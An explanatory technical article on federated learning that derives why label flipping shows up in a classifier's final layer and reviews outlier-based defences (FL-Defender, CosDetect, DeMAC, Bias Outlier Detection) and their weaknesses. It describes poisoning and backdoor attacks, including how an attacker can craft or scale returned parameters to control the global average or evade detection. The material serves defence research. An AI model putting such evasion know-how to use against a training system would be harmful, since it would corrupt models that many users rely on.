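# Detecting poisoned clients in federated learning from outliers in the final layer, and the limits of the method

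## Federated learning, poisoned clients and the final layer

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, cars or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server combines the copies into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type make good training data, but much of it is too private to collect.

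Because the server never receives the clients' data, a client can train on falsified examples and damage the global model for everyone who uses it. One family of defences tries to detect such clients by examining the final layer of the models they send back. In a classifier, this layer has a separate set of parameters for each class.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the global parameters w_t, picks a random subset of clients and sends them these parameters. Each chosen client k starts from w_t and makes a few passes over its n_k examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error. It then returns its new parameters, and the server takes a weighted average:

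$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here n is the total number of examples across the participating clients, so a client with 2,000 examples counts twice as much as one with 1,000. Some systems drop the weights. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for vehicles that jointly learn to classify road surfaces, counts every accepted client equally, because an attacker could otherwise gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset.

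The server receives one full set of parameters from each participating client. Subtracting the parameters it sent out gives the client's update, w_{t+1}^k − w_t. Updates are comparable because all the clients in a round start from the same parameters, so any difference between two updates comes from the clients' data, how they trained, or chance in the order of the examples.

The server does not receive the images or their labels, nor any proof that a client ran the prescribed training. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, stress that this is deliberate, since the method is meant to keep the data private. Some deployments also use cryptography to hide the individual updates, so the server cannot compare them.

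### Three kinds of attack

In a label-flipping attack, a client changes the labels on some of its training examples and then trains as usual. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a client that relabels all its pictures of airplanes as birds. The attacker hopes the global model will learn to classify airplanes (the source class) as birds (the target class). The attack takes almost no skill, because the attacker only edits labels and doesn't have to change the training software. It can still be dangerous. In the road-surface system of Liu and Papadimitratos, a car that relabels "uneven" roads as "smooth" teaches every other car to underestimate a hazard.

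In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer when a trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels cars correctly except for those with a racing stripe, which it labels as birds. The trigger can also be artificial, such as the small patch of pixels used as an example in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reserves the term "semantic" for triggers that occur naturally in the input, like the colour of a car. With a semantic trigger, the attacker does not need to alter the picture when the model is in use.

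Untargeted model poisoning aims to make the global model bad at everything. The attacker can write the returned parameters directly, without tampering with any data. If the server takes a plain average, one malicious client is enough. Suppose ten clients count equally, and the attacker controls one and knows or can guess what the other nine will send. The attacker multiplies the parameters it wants the global model to have by ten, subtracts the sum of the other nine sets, and returns the result. The average then equals the parameters the attacker wanted.

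Some rules for combining client models resist extreme values, which makes poisoning harder but not impossible. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) attacked Krum, a rule that adopts the single client model closest to its neighbours instead of averaging them all. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they raised the global model's error rate from 0.11 to 0.75.

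These kinds of attack overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or altering parameters, and label flipping can involve more than one pair of classes. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against label flipping on attackers who swap the ten classes in pairs, mislabelling all their data.

Most of this research assumes an honest server and a minority of malicious clients. Fang and colleagues, like Liu and Papadimitratos, keep the attackers below half of all clients, and Rahman and colleagues go no higher than 40%. A defence that looks for outliers almost has to assume an honest majority, because it flags clients that differ from most of the others. If most clients flipped the same labels in the same way, the honest ones would stand out.

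Researchers make different assumptions about what a malicious client can do. Tolpegin and colleagues assume it can change only its data, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume it also controls the training procedure and the parameters it returns.

Even assuming that a minority of clients are compromised may overstate the threat. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the literature assumes percentages of compromised clients that do not occur in real deployments. Their analysis concerns untargeted attacks, but the 30% and 40% shares common in label-flipping experiments are open to the same doubt, so experiments that use them are best read as stress tests.

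### The final layer as a table

An image classifier does its work in two stages. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The final layer turns the features into one score per class. If h is the list of features, the score of class c is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

where w_c is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b_c is a single number, the bias. A further step converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the model's answer.

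The final layer is a table with one row for each class, one column for each feature, and a column for the biases. All classes share the features, but only the "dog" row produces the dog score. In the rest of the network, a single parameter usually has no clear link to one class.

The table is also small. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, each row holds 512 weights and a bias, so ten classes take up 10 × 513 = 5,130 parameters. Rahman and colleagues give the whole network's size as 11.2 million parameters, which makes the final layer about 0.05% of the model. Comparing clients on this layer alone takes the server little computation and leaves out millions of parameters that may vary for reasons unrelated to the attack. Tolpegin and colleagues used this idea in an early method for detecting poisoned clients, which compares clients by a single class row.

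### How much harm label flipping does

The same study measured the damage the attack does without a defence. Its main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten equally large classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Tolpegin and colleagues divided the training images at random among 50 clients, 1,000 each, so every client held roughly the same mix of classes. Five clients took part in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients labelled all their dog images as cats. The results are averages over ten runs.

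The natural measure of harm is source-class recall, the share of test images from the source class that the global model classifies correctly. With 20% of clients malicious, recall for dogs fell by 25.4 percentage points. With 30% it fell by 49.5 points, to 19.7%, and with 40% it fell to zero.

Overall accuracy, meanwhile, went from 78.3% to 74.4%.

Overall accuracy fell much less than recall for dogs because it averages the recalls of ten classes, each with a tenth of the test images. Recall for dogs was about 69% without poisoning, so losing all of it would by itself lower overall accuracy by only 6.9 points. The measured drop was 3.9 points, so average recall for the other classes must have risen. This is likely because a model that never predicts "dog" also never mislabels cats as dogs. The explanation is consistent with runs with 10% malicious clients, where recall for dogs fell by 6.1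 points and recall for cats rose by 3.0, while the combined change over the other eight classes was 0.17 points.

An operator who watched only overall accuracy would see a model about four points worse than expected, which could have many innocent causes. The attack is even harder to notice with more classes, since completely losing one of 100 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by at most one point. The drop is larger when there are fewer classes. Liu and Papadimitratos trained a ResNet-18 to tell four road materials apart, with 30% of the clients relabelling gravel as asphalt. Without a defence, recall for gravel fell from 82.2% to 35.5%, and overall accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.2%.

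If the server had correctly labelled test data, it could detect the damage by measuring recall for each class, but this would not identify the clients responsible.

Finding poisoned clients is worthwhile even late in training, because the harm fades once the attackers stop. When Tolpegin and colleagues confined the poisoning to the first 75 rounds, the final model had roughly the same recall as one that nobody had attacked. The clients that took part near the end mattered most. On CIFAR-10, final source-class recall averaged 12 points lower when the last round included at least one malicious client than when it included none.

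### Label skew

The even split in these experiments makes any method that looks for outliers seem more effective than it would be with real clients. If all honest clients hold the same mix of classes, their updates resemble one another, so a poisoned update is easier to spot. Real clients hold different mixes; for example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs cars, and a vehicle in the far north records more ice than one in the south. These differences in how often each class occurs are called label skew.

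Skewed client data can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) found that plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on pooled data.

To skew the mix of classes across clients, experimenters draw each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A number, α, controls how uneven they are. Clients have nearly the same mix of classes when α is large, and nearly all of a client's data comes from one class when α is close to zero. With ten classes and the same α for each, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at α = 1 and about 21 at α = 0.1. Experimenters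 usually call α = 1 moderate skew and α = 0.1 strong skew.

The same α can produce different amounts of skew in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) applies α to each class, as above, and already describes 0.5 as severe. Hsu and colleagues first multiply α by the overall share of each class. With ten equal classes, their α = 1 therefore produces the skew that others would write as α = 0.1.

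Rahman and colleagues instead divide each class among the clients, so the datasets also differ in size. Their 20 clients held between 1,244 and 4,835 images at α = 1, and between 143 and 10,704 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, an honest client may have very few examples, nearly all from one or two classes, and this alone will make its update look unusual.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two measures describe the state of the global model. Source-class recall is the share of source-class test examples that the model classifies correctly. For label flipping from one class to another, the attack success rate is the share of these examples that the model assigns to the target class. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can also assign source-class examples to a third class. In the gravel experiment, recall was 35.5% and attack success was 44.1%, so about a fifth of the gravel images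 received other labels. For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen answer.

Two more measures of the detector are detection recall, the share of attackers it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of honest clients it flags. Suppose there are 8 malicious and 12 honest clients, and the detector flags 6 of the malicious clients and 3 of the honest ones. Detection recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and the false-positive rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The average still includes updates from two attackers and leaves out those from three honest clients.

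Both rates depend on when the clients are counted. Rahman and colleagues count the clients that a defence has excluded by the final round, so a method that gathers evidence slowly can still score 100%. A detector that judges each round separately does not have this advantage.

The rates also don't measure how many of the flagged clients are honest, which depends heavily on the share of attackers. In the example, one flagged client in three is honest. If the two rates stay the same but only 4 of 100 clients are malicious, which is closer to the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, the detector flags 3 attackers and 24 honest clients.

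## Why training on poisoned labels changes the final layer

A label enters the training calculation at the final layer, so a false label affects that layer most directly. For a single example, the gradient formula gives the effect exactly. The formula is only a guide to a real client's update, which results from training on thousands of examples over hundreds of small steps.

### The gradient of a class row

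The softmax function turns the class scores z_c into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the prediction was. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. If the label is class k, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

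The loss is zero when the model assigns the labelled class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, and a training step moves every parameter a short way against its slope. To find the slopes in the final layer, start with the scores. Raising z_c raises the second term of the loss at the rate p_c. It changes the first term only if c is the labelled class, and then at the rate −1. Therefore

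$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. This number is the error at class c. It is negative for the labelled class and positive for the others, and the errors add up to zero.

The score is z_c = w_c · h + b_c, so changing a weight alters the score in proportion to the feature it multiplies, and changing the bias alters the score one for one. This gives the gradient of the whole class row:

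$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = p_c - y_c$$

A training step moves the row of the labelled class towards the features of the example, so similar pictures score higher on that class. It moves all the other rows away from those features.

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to explain why label flipping shows up in the final layer. Its version has an extra factor, equal to 1 in an ordinary classifier, for an activation function on the output. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) starts from the same formulas to show that a curious server can threaten a client's privacy by working out which labels the client trained on.

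### The effect of one flipped label

Suppose there are three classes and the model gives a picture the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the picture has its true label, class 1, the errors are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If an attacker has relabelled it as class 2, the errors are (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Subtracting the errors for the true label from those for the false label leaves (1, −1, 0).

The difference is the same whatever the model predicts, because the prediction appears in both sets of errors and cancels:

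| Prediction | Errors, true label (class 1) | Errors, flipped label (class 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.70, −0.80, 0.10) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) | (1, −1, 0) |

The gradient for each row of the final layer is the error for that class multiplied by the feature vector h. Flipping a label from the source class to the target class therefore adds h to the gradient of the source row, subtracts h from that of the target row, and leaves the gradients of the other rows unchanged.

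For example, suppose the picture has features h = (2, 0, 1) and the model in the first row of the table takes one step of size 0.1 in the final layer. With the true label, the picture's score for class 1 rises by 0.18 and its score for class 2 falls by 0.12. With the flipped label, the score for class 1 falls by 0.42 and the score for class 2 rises by 0.48. The score for class 3 falls by 0.06 in both cases.

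The second line of the table describes a model late in training, when it is almost certain of the right answer. Honest training has little left to correct, so the honest errors have shrunk almost to zero, while the flipped errors have grown. The flipped errors are 2.9 times as large as the honest ones in the first line and 57 times as large in the second, measured by length (the square root of the sum of squares).

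In the third line the attack has already succeeded, so the model classifies the picture as the attacker wants. The honest client now has much larger errors than the attacker. A large change in the final layer therefore doesn't prove poisoning, even though the errors from honest and flipped labels differ as much as before.

During an attack, the honest clients and the attackers pull the global model in opposite directions on source-class examples. Jebreel and colleagues argue that this conflict keeps the gradients of the source and target rows large, while those of the other rows shrink as the model learns. They found that the source and target rows had larger gradients throughout training, with 10% and 30% of clients malicious, on evenly divided MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 with α = 1.

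### From one example to a client's update

A client averages the gradient over a batch of examples. If it relabels a fraction f of its examples from one class to another, the average gradient of the source row shifts by f times the average features of the relabelled examples. The target row shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

A simple example shows the effect on the biases. A client has 100 pictures, ten from each of ten classes, and a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and splits the remaining 0.3 evenly among the other nine. With honest labels, the ten dog pictures contribute −0.3 each to the gradient of the dog bias, and the other 90 pictures contribute about 0.033 each. The total is −3 + 3 = 0, and the same holds for every other class. If the client relabels all its dogs as cats, the average gradient becomes 0.1 for the dog bias and −0.1 for the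 cat bias, and stays at zero for the other eight. Relabelling only five of the dogs halves both figures, so a client that flips few labels changes the gradient only slightly.

Swapping the labels of two equally common classes, as the attackers do in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, has no effect on the biases at this first step because the two flips cancel. In the weights, they cancel only partly, leaving f times the difference between the average features of the two classes. This difference is small if the earlier layers produce similar features for both classes.

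All these figures are for the first training step, when every client still has the same model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jebreel and colleagues, each of the 20 clients went through its 2,500 images three times in batches of 32, which takes about 235 steps.

After the first step, the formula still gives each gradient, but the errors and features in it change. As the attacker's copy of the model learns to classify dogs as cats, the errors on the relabelled dogs shrink and the two rows move more slowly. Training also adjusts the earlier layers, which may move the features of dogs closer to those of cats, so the final layer needs to change less. The server has only the models from before and after local training. Chen and Vikalo warn that simple interpolation between the two can be highly inaccurate, because the predictions do not change at a steady rate.

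The training algorithm also gives the steps unequal weight. Many clients use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so an early gradient keeps changing the parameters for many steps. Chen and Vikalo derive the resulting weights. At a momentum of 0.9, the value Jebreel and colleagues use in their experiments, the first gradients of a long run have almost ten times the weight of the last. This helps detection because the exact calculation describes the early gradients best. Some federated algorithms instead penalise clients for moving far from the global model, which reduces the weight of the early steps.

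Much of the information about labels can still be recovered. With an untrained VGG-16, an image network, Chen and Vikalo recovered essentially all the labels in batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images after one local epoch, and 94.6% of them after ten. Their method needs a small labelled dataset at the server, and they used 100 images per class. It works less well on trained models, because the gradients of an accurate model are small and easily lost in noise. When the global model reached 80% accuracy, they recovered about 80% of the labels.

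### Why the whole model dilutes the signal

Changing the labels of dog images to "cat" directly affects two rows of the final layer's weight matrix, the ones for dog and cat. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, these rows contain fewer than one in ten thousand of the model's parameters.

The attack also changes the earlier layers, but those changes are harder to recognise. Training computes each earlier layer's errors from the errors of the layers after it, so the effects of the two rows mix with those of the other eight. Jebreel and colleagues add that early layers usually extract features that serve every class, so the updates from honest clients and attackers differ little there. Most parameters in a large network are also redundant.

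To see the effect, the researchers reduced each client's update to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For a small digit classifier with about 22,000 parameters, the 30 malicious clients out of 100 were separate from the rest whichever parameters the researchers plotted. For ResNet-18, with 6 malicious clients out of 20, the two groups were hard to tell apart in plots of the whole update but clearly separate in plots of the final layer. Both tests divided the data evenly among clients. When the data was divided unevenly (α = 1), even the final layer no longer separated the ResNet-18 clients well, and plotting only its source and target rows separated them better.

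The final layer therefore also dilutes the signal. Eight of its ten rows have no direct connection with a flip from dog to cat, and in a model with 100 classes, 98 rows would have none. In a two-class model, every parameter of the final layer is involved.

In *FL-Defender*, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) measured how far each of 20 final-layer updates, four of them poisoned, deviated from the group's centre. Even with evenly divided data, the poisoned updates were hard to tell from the honest ones until the researchers compressed the final layer to its two main directions of variation.

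### One client trained with true and false labels

The most direct measurement of dilution is a controlled comparison by Jebreel and colleagues. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among clients and had one client train a ResNet-18 honestly on its share. The same client then relabelled its cats as dogs and trained on the poisoned data. The pictures were the same both times, so the two updates differ because of the labels and chance variation in training.

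The researchers divided the two updates by the learning rate (the step size), then compared their lengths and measured the angle between them. At 0 degrees, the updates point the same way; at 90 degrees, they are at right angles; and at 180 degrees, they point in opposite directions.

| Parameters compared | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
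| Final layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Source and target rows | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

Over the whole model, the poisoned and honest updates are almost indistinguishable. In the source and target rows, the poisoned update is 2.8 times as long as the honest one and points partly against it. This fits the calculation, since honest training moves the cat row towards the features of cats and poisoned training moves it away. In the other eight rows, the poisoned update is only 18 degrees from the honest one and about a fifth longer.

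The whole-model figures are suspiciously large. Multiplying 351,123 by the learning rate of 0.01 gives a change of about 3,500, so a typical parameter moved by about 1, while the weights of such a network are normally much smaller than that. The comparison probably included the running statistics that ResNet-18 uses to normalise its features, which can change a great deal whatever the labels are. If so, 0.41 degrees understates the difference between the trained weights, though a server that compared everything it received would have the same problem.

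The figures for the final layer contain a smaller inconsistency. If the layer's ten rows consist of the two groups in the table, their honest lengths should combine to 60.0 (the square root of 23.38² + 55.30²), but the table gives 72.94. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the contrast between the groups, but the decimals are not very reliable.

The comparison also covers only one client, one pair of classes and evenly divided data. It has no second honest run to measure how much two updates differ by chance. The closest available baseline is the 18-degree angle in the unrelated rows, and 115 degrees is much larger.

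### The limits of the calculation

The derivation compares a poisoned update with the one the same client would have sent if it had trained honestly. The server never receives that honest update, so it has to compare the client with other clients, and the formula does not guarantee that honest clients send similar updates.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analyse the problem for softmax regression. This is a classifier with only a final layer, which takes the pixel values themselves as its features. Every error lies between −1 and 1, so false labels can push a client's gradient only so far. Peng and colleagues prove that, for non-negative features, the distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient is at most

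$$2\sqrt{K}\,\max_k \lVert \bar{h}_k \rVert$$

where K is the number of classes and h̄_k is the average feature list of client k.

Peng and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form for the distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. When each client holds pictures of only one class, an honest client's gradient can therefore be about as far from the average as a poisoned client's. In their experiments on MNIST with nine honest clients and one poisoned client, the largest honest distance was close to the poisoned one in this extreme case. Differences in class mix affect the same rows as false labels do. *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) found that the final layer was the least similar layer across clients with different mixes.

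The derivation also covers only attacks that replace one label with another and then train as usual. In a backdoor attack, the client relabels only the examples that contain the trigger and keeps the true labels on its other source-class examples. Training on those correctly labelled examples pulls the source and target rows back towards the values an honest client would produce, so Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer expect backdoors to be harder to spot in the final layer than label flipping.

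An attacker who writes the returned parameters directly does not have to follow the formula. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction for clients that train together without a central server: label poisoning can have a bounded effect on a client's gradient, whereas an attacker who can manipulate the client's model or data at will can cause unbounded deviations. Such an attacker can also return the final layer that honest training would produce and make the harmful changes in earlier layers.

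## Computing an outlier score from final-layer updates

The server can't determine what a client would have sent after honest training, so it compares the client's update with a reference it can compute, such as the median of all updates in the round. The outlier score measures how far the update is from that reference. Published methods differ in which parameters they compare, which reference they use and where they set the cut-off.

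### From a returned model to a score

The first step is to subtract the global model from each client's returned model, which gives the client's update. Training changes the weights only slightly, so the returned models look alike even if their updates point in opposite directions. Suppose a class row has two weights, which start at (10, 0), and two clients return (10.1, 0.5) and (10.1, −0.5). The returned rows are less than 6 degrees apart, but the updates, (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5), are 157 degrees apart.

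The server then extracts the parameters to compare, which can be the whole final layer, some of its class rows or only the biases. A smaller selection dilutes the signal less if it includes the attacked classes, but the defender usually doesn't know which classes those are. Other layers can also provide a compact set of parameters. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, uses the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network.

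Next comes normalisation. Dividing an update by its length leaves only its direction, so a client no longer stands out just because it trained for longer. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates a and b is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Alternatively, the server can standardise each parameter across clients by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a few parameters with large changes from dominating the comparison, but it gives parameters that vary only by chance the same weight as the others.

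The reference value should not move much when attackers send extreme values. If four honest clients change a parameter by 0.20, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30, and an attacker changes it by −5, the mean is −0.79 but the median is 0.25. If distance were measured from the mean, the honest clients would look almost as unusual as a mild attacker.

The last step is choosing a cut-off. A fixed cut-off is risky because scores spread out in some rounds and bunch together in others. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the range can vary so much that fixed limits let every update through. Most of the scores below therefore use a cut-off that depends on the other clients in the round, but some of these rules flag a set share of clients even when there is no attack.

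### Plotting the row of the source class

The early method of Tolpegin and colleagues uses only the row of the class that the server suspects of being the source. For each client i in each round r, the server subtracts the global model and keeps this row. It collects the rows from many rounds, standardises each parameter and applies principal component analysis. Each standardised row ũ becomes a point with two coordinates:

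$$(v_1 \cdot \tilde{u}_{r,i},\; v_2 \cdot \tilde{u}_{r,i})$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions in which the collected rows vary most. The server then plots the points.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They kept the data evenly divided among 50 clients, made 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of the clients malicious, and plotted the updates from all rounds after the tenth. In every plot, the malicious updates formed a separate cluster. At 2%, the single attacker took part in about one round in ten and contributed about 19 of the 950 plotted updates.

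The clusters stayed apart over 190 rounds, which is surprising because updates change as the model learns. The published algorithm may explain this. It subtracts the average the server computed at the end of the round, instead of the model the clients started from. If the experiments did the same, each point shows how a client differed from the average of the five clients in its round, and any change common to all five is removed.

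The method produces a plot, and a person has to decide from it which clients are poisoned. Tolpegin and colleagues therefore report no detection recall or false-positive rate. If the server doesn't know the source class, it has to repeat the analysis for each class, which means interpreting ten plots for CIFAR-10. Clusters can also form without an attack. If half the clients had many dog images and half had few, their final-layer updates for the dog class could form two groups.

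### Scores based on direction

CosDetect, the method of Yaldiz and colleagues (their paper also calls it CosDefense), compares each client with the global model instead of with other clients. If θ is the final layer of the global model and g_i is client i's update to that layer, the score is

$$s_i = \lvert \cos(\theta, g_i) \rvert$$

The server rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then excludes every client whose score is above the mean. The reasoning is that honest updates become less aligned with the existing weights as the model converges, while attackers who want to prevent convergence keep sending updates aligned with them.

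Yaldiz and colleagues ran 100 clients with skewed data, with ten taking part in each round, and made 30% of the clients malicious from round 200. The attackers used inner product manipulation rather than label flipping, crafting updates so that the combined update pointed against the true gradient. The average similarity rose sharply when the attack began. With their defence, the global model's accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 83.4% on MNIST, 67.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 52.0% on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, accuracy was about 10% on each, no better than guessing, and the better of the two rival defences reached at most 21.2%.

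These are large gains, but they don't show that CosDetect can detect label flipping. The cut-off is also crude, because at least one client is above the mean unless all the scores are equal, so the server excludes at least one client even when every client is honest. It excludes about half of the honest clients if their scores are spread evenly. The rescaling doesn't change this, because it moves the mean along with the scores. The detector in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) has the same weakness. It compresses each update, reconstructs it and excludes the clients whose reconstruction error is above the mean.

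FL-Defender, by Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, compares the clients with one another. The server computes the cosine similarity between the final-layer updates of every pair of clients, so each client gets a list of its similarities to all the others. An attacker's list should show high similarity to other attackers and low similarity to honest clients, while an honest client's list should show the reverse. Principal component analysis compresses each list to a pair of numbers, p_i. The median of these pairs, taken separately for each of the two numbers, is the centroid, and the client's score for the round is

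$$s_i = \cos(p_i, \text{centroid})$$

Honest clients should score near 1 and attackers near −1. The server adds up each client's scores over the rounds and subtracts the first quartile of these totals, the value that a quarter of the clients fall below. Clients with a negative result get no weight in the average, and the others are weighted by how far their totals exceed the quartile.

The tests used 20 clients, and none, two or four of them relabelled their dog images as cats. With four attackers and evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, FL-Defender raised recall for dogs from 44.0% to 65.1% and lowered attack success from 33.6% to 15.0%. At α = 1, it raised recall from 44.2% to 58.1% and lowered attack success from 29.6% to 16.6%. Plain averaging mistook about 15% of dogs for cats even without an attack, so FL-Defender removed nearly all of the errors that the attack added. In a two-class test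 on film reviews, the attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative, and FL-Defender lowered attack success from 54.0% to 13.6%.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer report no detection rates, but the quartile rule implies a high false-positive rate. With 20 clients, it removes about five, so it discards an honest client even if it catches all four attackers, and about five honest clients if nobody is attacking. The centroid is also less informative without an attack. Principal component analysis normally centers the points at zero, so when a small group of attackers lies on one side of zero, the centroid falls among the honest clients on the other. If no group stands apart, the centroid lies close to zero and its direction is almost arbitrary. Some honest clients will then score near −1, although the effect may average out over many rounds.

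Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer prefer angles to distances because attackers can shrink or stretch their updates to avoid detection but must keep the direction to achieve their goal. However, direction alone doesn't show how far an update will move the global model. An attacker who multiplies an update by 30 leaves every cosine unchanged while gaining 30 times the influence on a plain average, so a server that scores only direction also needs to limit the length of updates. When a client has little left to learn, its update may be very short and its direction largely due to chance. Dividing by the length then gives this noise the same weight as a large, deliberate change.

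### Scores based on size

Yang, Gu and He, in *DeMAC*, use only the size of the final-layer gradient. Their GradScore is its length:

$$\text{GradScore}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{i,j}^2}$$

The server ranks the clients by outlier score and removes the highest-scoring ones. Yang and colleagues assume that the server is given the number of attackers in the round, so their experiments test the ranking but not whether the server could choose a cut-off without that number.

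The score should work best late in training, when only false labels still produce large errors. DeMAC therefore waits until the global model's accuracy, which the server measures on labelled validation data, has stopped changing much. By contrast, *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) looks for outliers after the second round, because repeated averaging makes the clients' weights more alike. The two recommendations are compatible because complete sets of weights can grow more alike while the gap between honest and poisoned gradients widens.

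Yang and colleagues tested backdoor attacks with 100 clients, ten per round. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, an attacker planted the backdoor in a single round and multiplied its update by 30. The results depended strongly on label skew and timing:

| Dirichlet α | Round of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 400 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 99.98% |
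| 0.1 | 600 | 2.4% |

The failure at α = 0.1 was probably due more to the waiting rule than to GradScore. With strong skew, the model's accuracy may still have been fluctuating at round 400, so detection would not yet have started. An experiment on MNIST supports this explanation: at α = 0.1, loosening the waiting rule slightly so that detection began earlier cut attack success from 99.8% to 1.3%.

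An update can also be large for harmless reasons, mainly because the client has a large dataset. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rahman and colleagues at α = 0.1, the smallest client took 15 training steps per round and the largest about 1,000. In a controlled comparison by Jebreel and colleagues, flipping cat labels to dog lengthened the final-layer update by only 37%. A score based only on update size would therefore often flag the client with the most data instead of the attacker.

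Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker can't change its GradScore by scaling its update, but the proof assumes the gradient is computed from the client's own data, which the server doesn't have. If the server instead calculates the gradient's length from the returned parameters, an attacker who halves its update also halves its score. This weakens the attack too, so the attacker has to give up some influence to become harder to detect.

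### Scores based on biases alone

The final layer's biases take the least computation to inspect and are the easiest to interpret. At the first training step, the gradient of each bias is the average probability that the model gives to its class, minus the share of the client's examples with that label. The bias updates therefore show which labels are more or less common in the client's data than the model predicts.

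Bias gradients don't show which pictures carry each label. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. One client has ten pictures of each class and relabels its dogs as cats. Another is honest and has 20 cats, no dogs and ten pictures of each other class. Both have a bias gradient of 0.1 for dogs, −0.1 for cats and 0 for everything else. The server can distinguish the two clients by their weights, because the attacker's cat row moves partly towards the features of dogs.

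In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues reduce the biases further, to four statistics. Their method, Bias Outlier Detection, computes the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of each client's final-layer bias updates. A client passes if its minimum is above one cut-off, its maximum is below another, and either its standard deviation or its skewness is low enough. Each cut-off is a percentile of that statistic across the clients in the round.

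The first test was a backdoor attack on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, with one attacker among ten clients. Bias Outlier Detection reduced the attack's success rate from 91.0% to 8.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79.5% to 73.7%. The next test used Federated EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which different clients have different mixes of data. The attack's success rate was 0.84% when 10% of clients were malicious, but rose to 98.7% when 30% were. Adding a second defence, which reverses changes that too few of the remaining clients agree on, reduced it to 1.5%.

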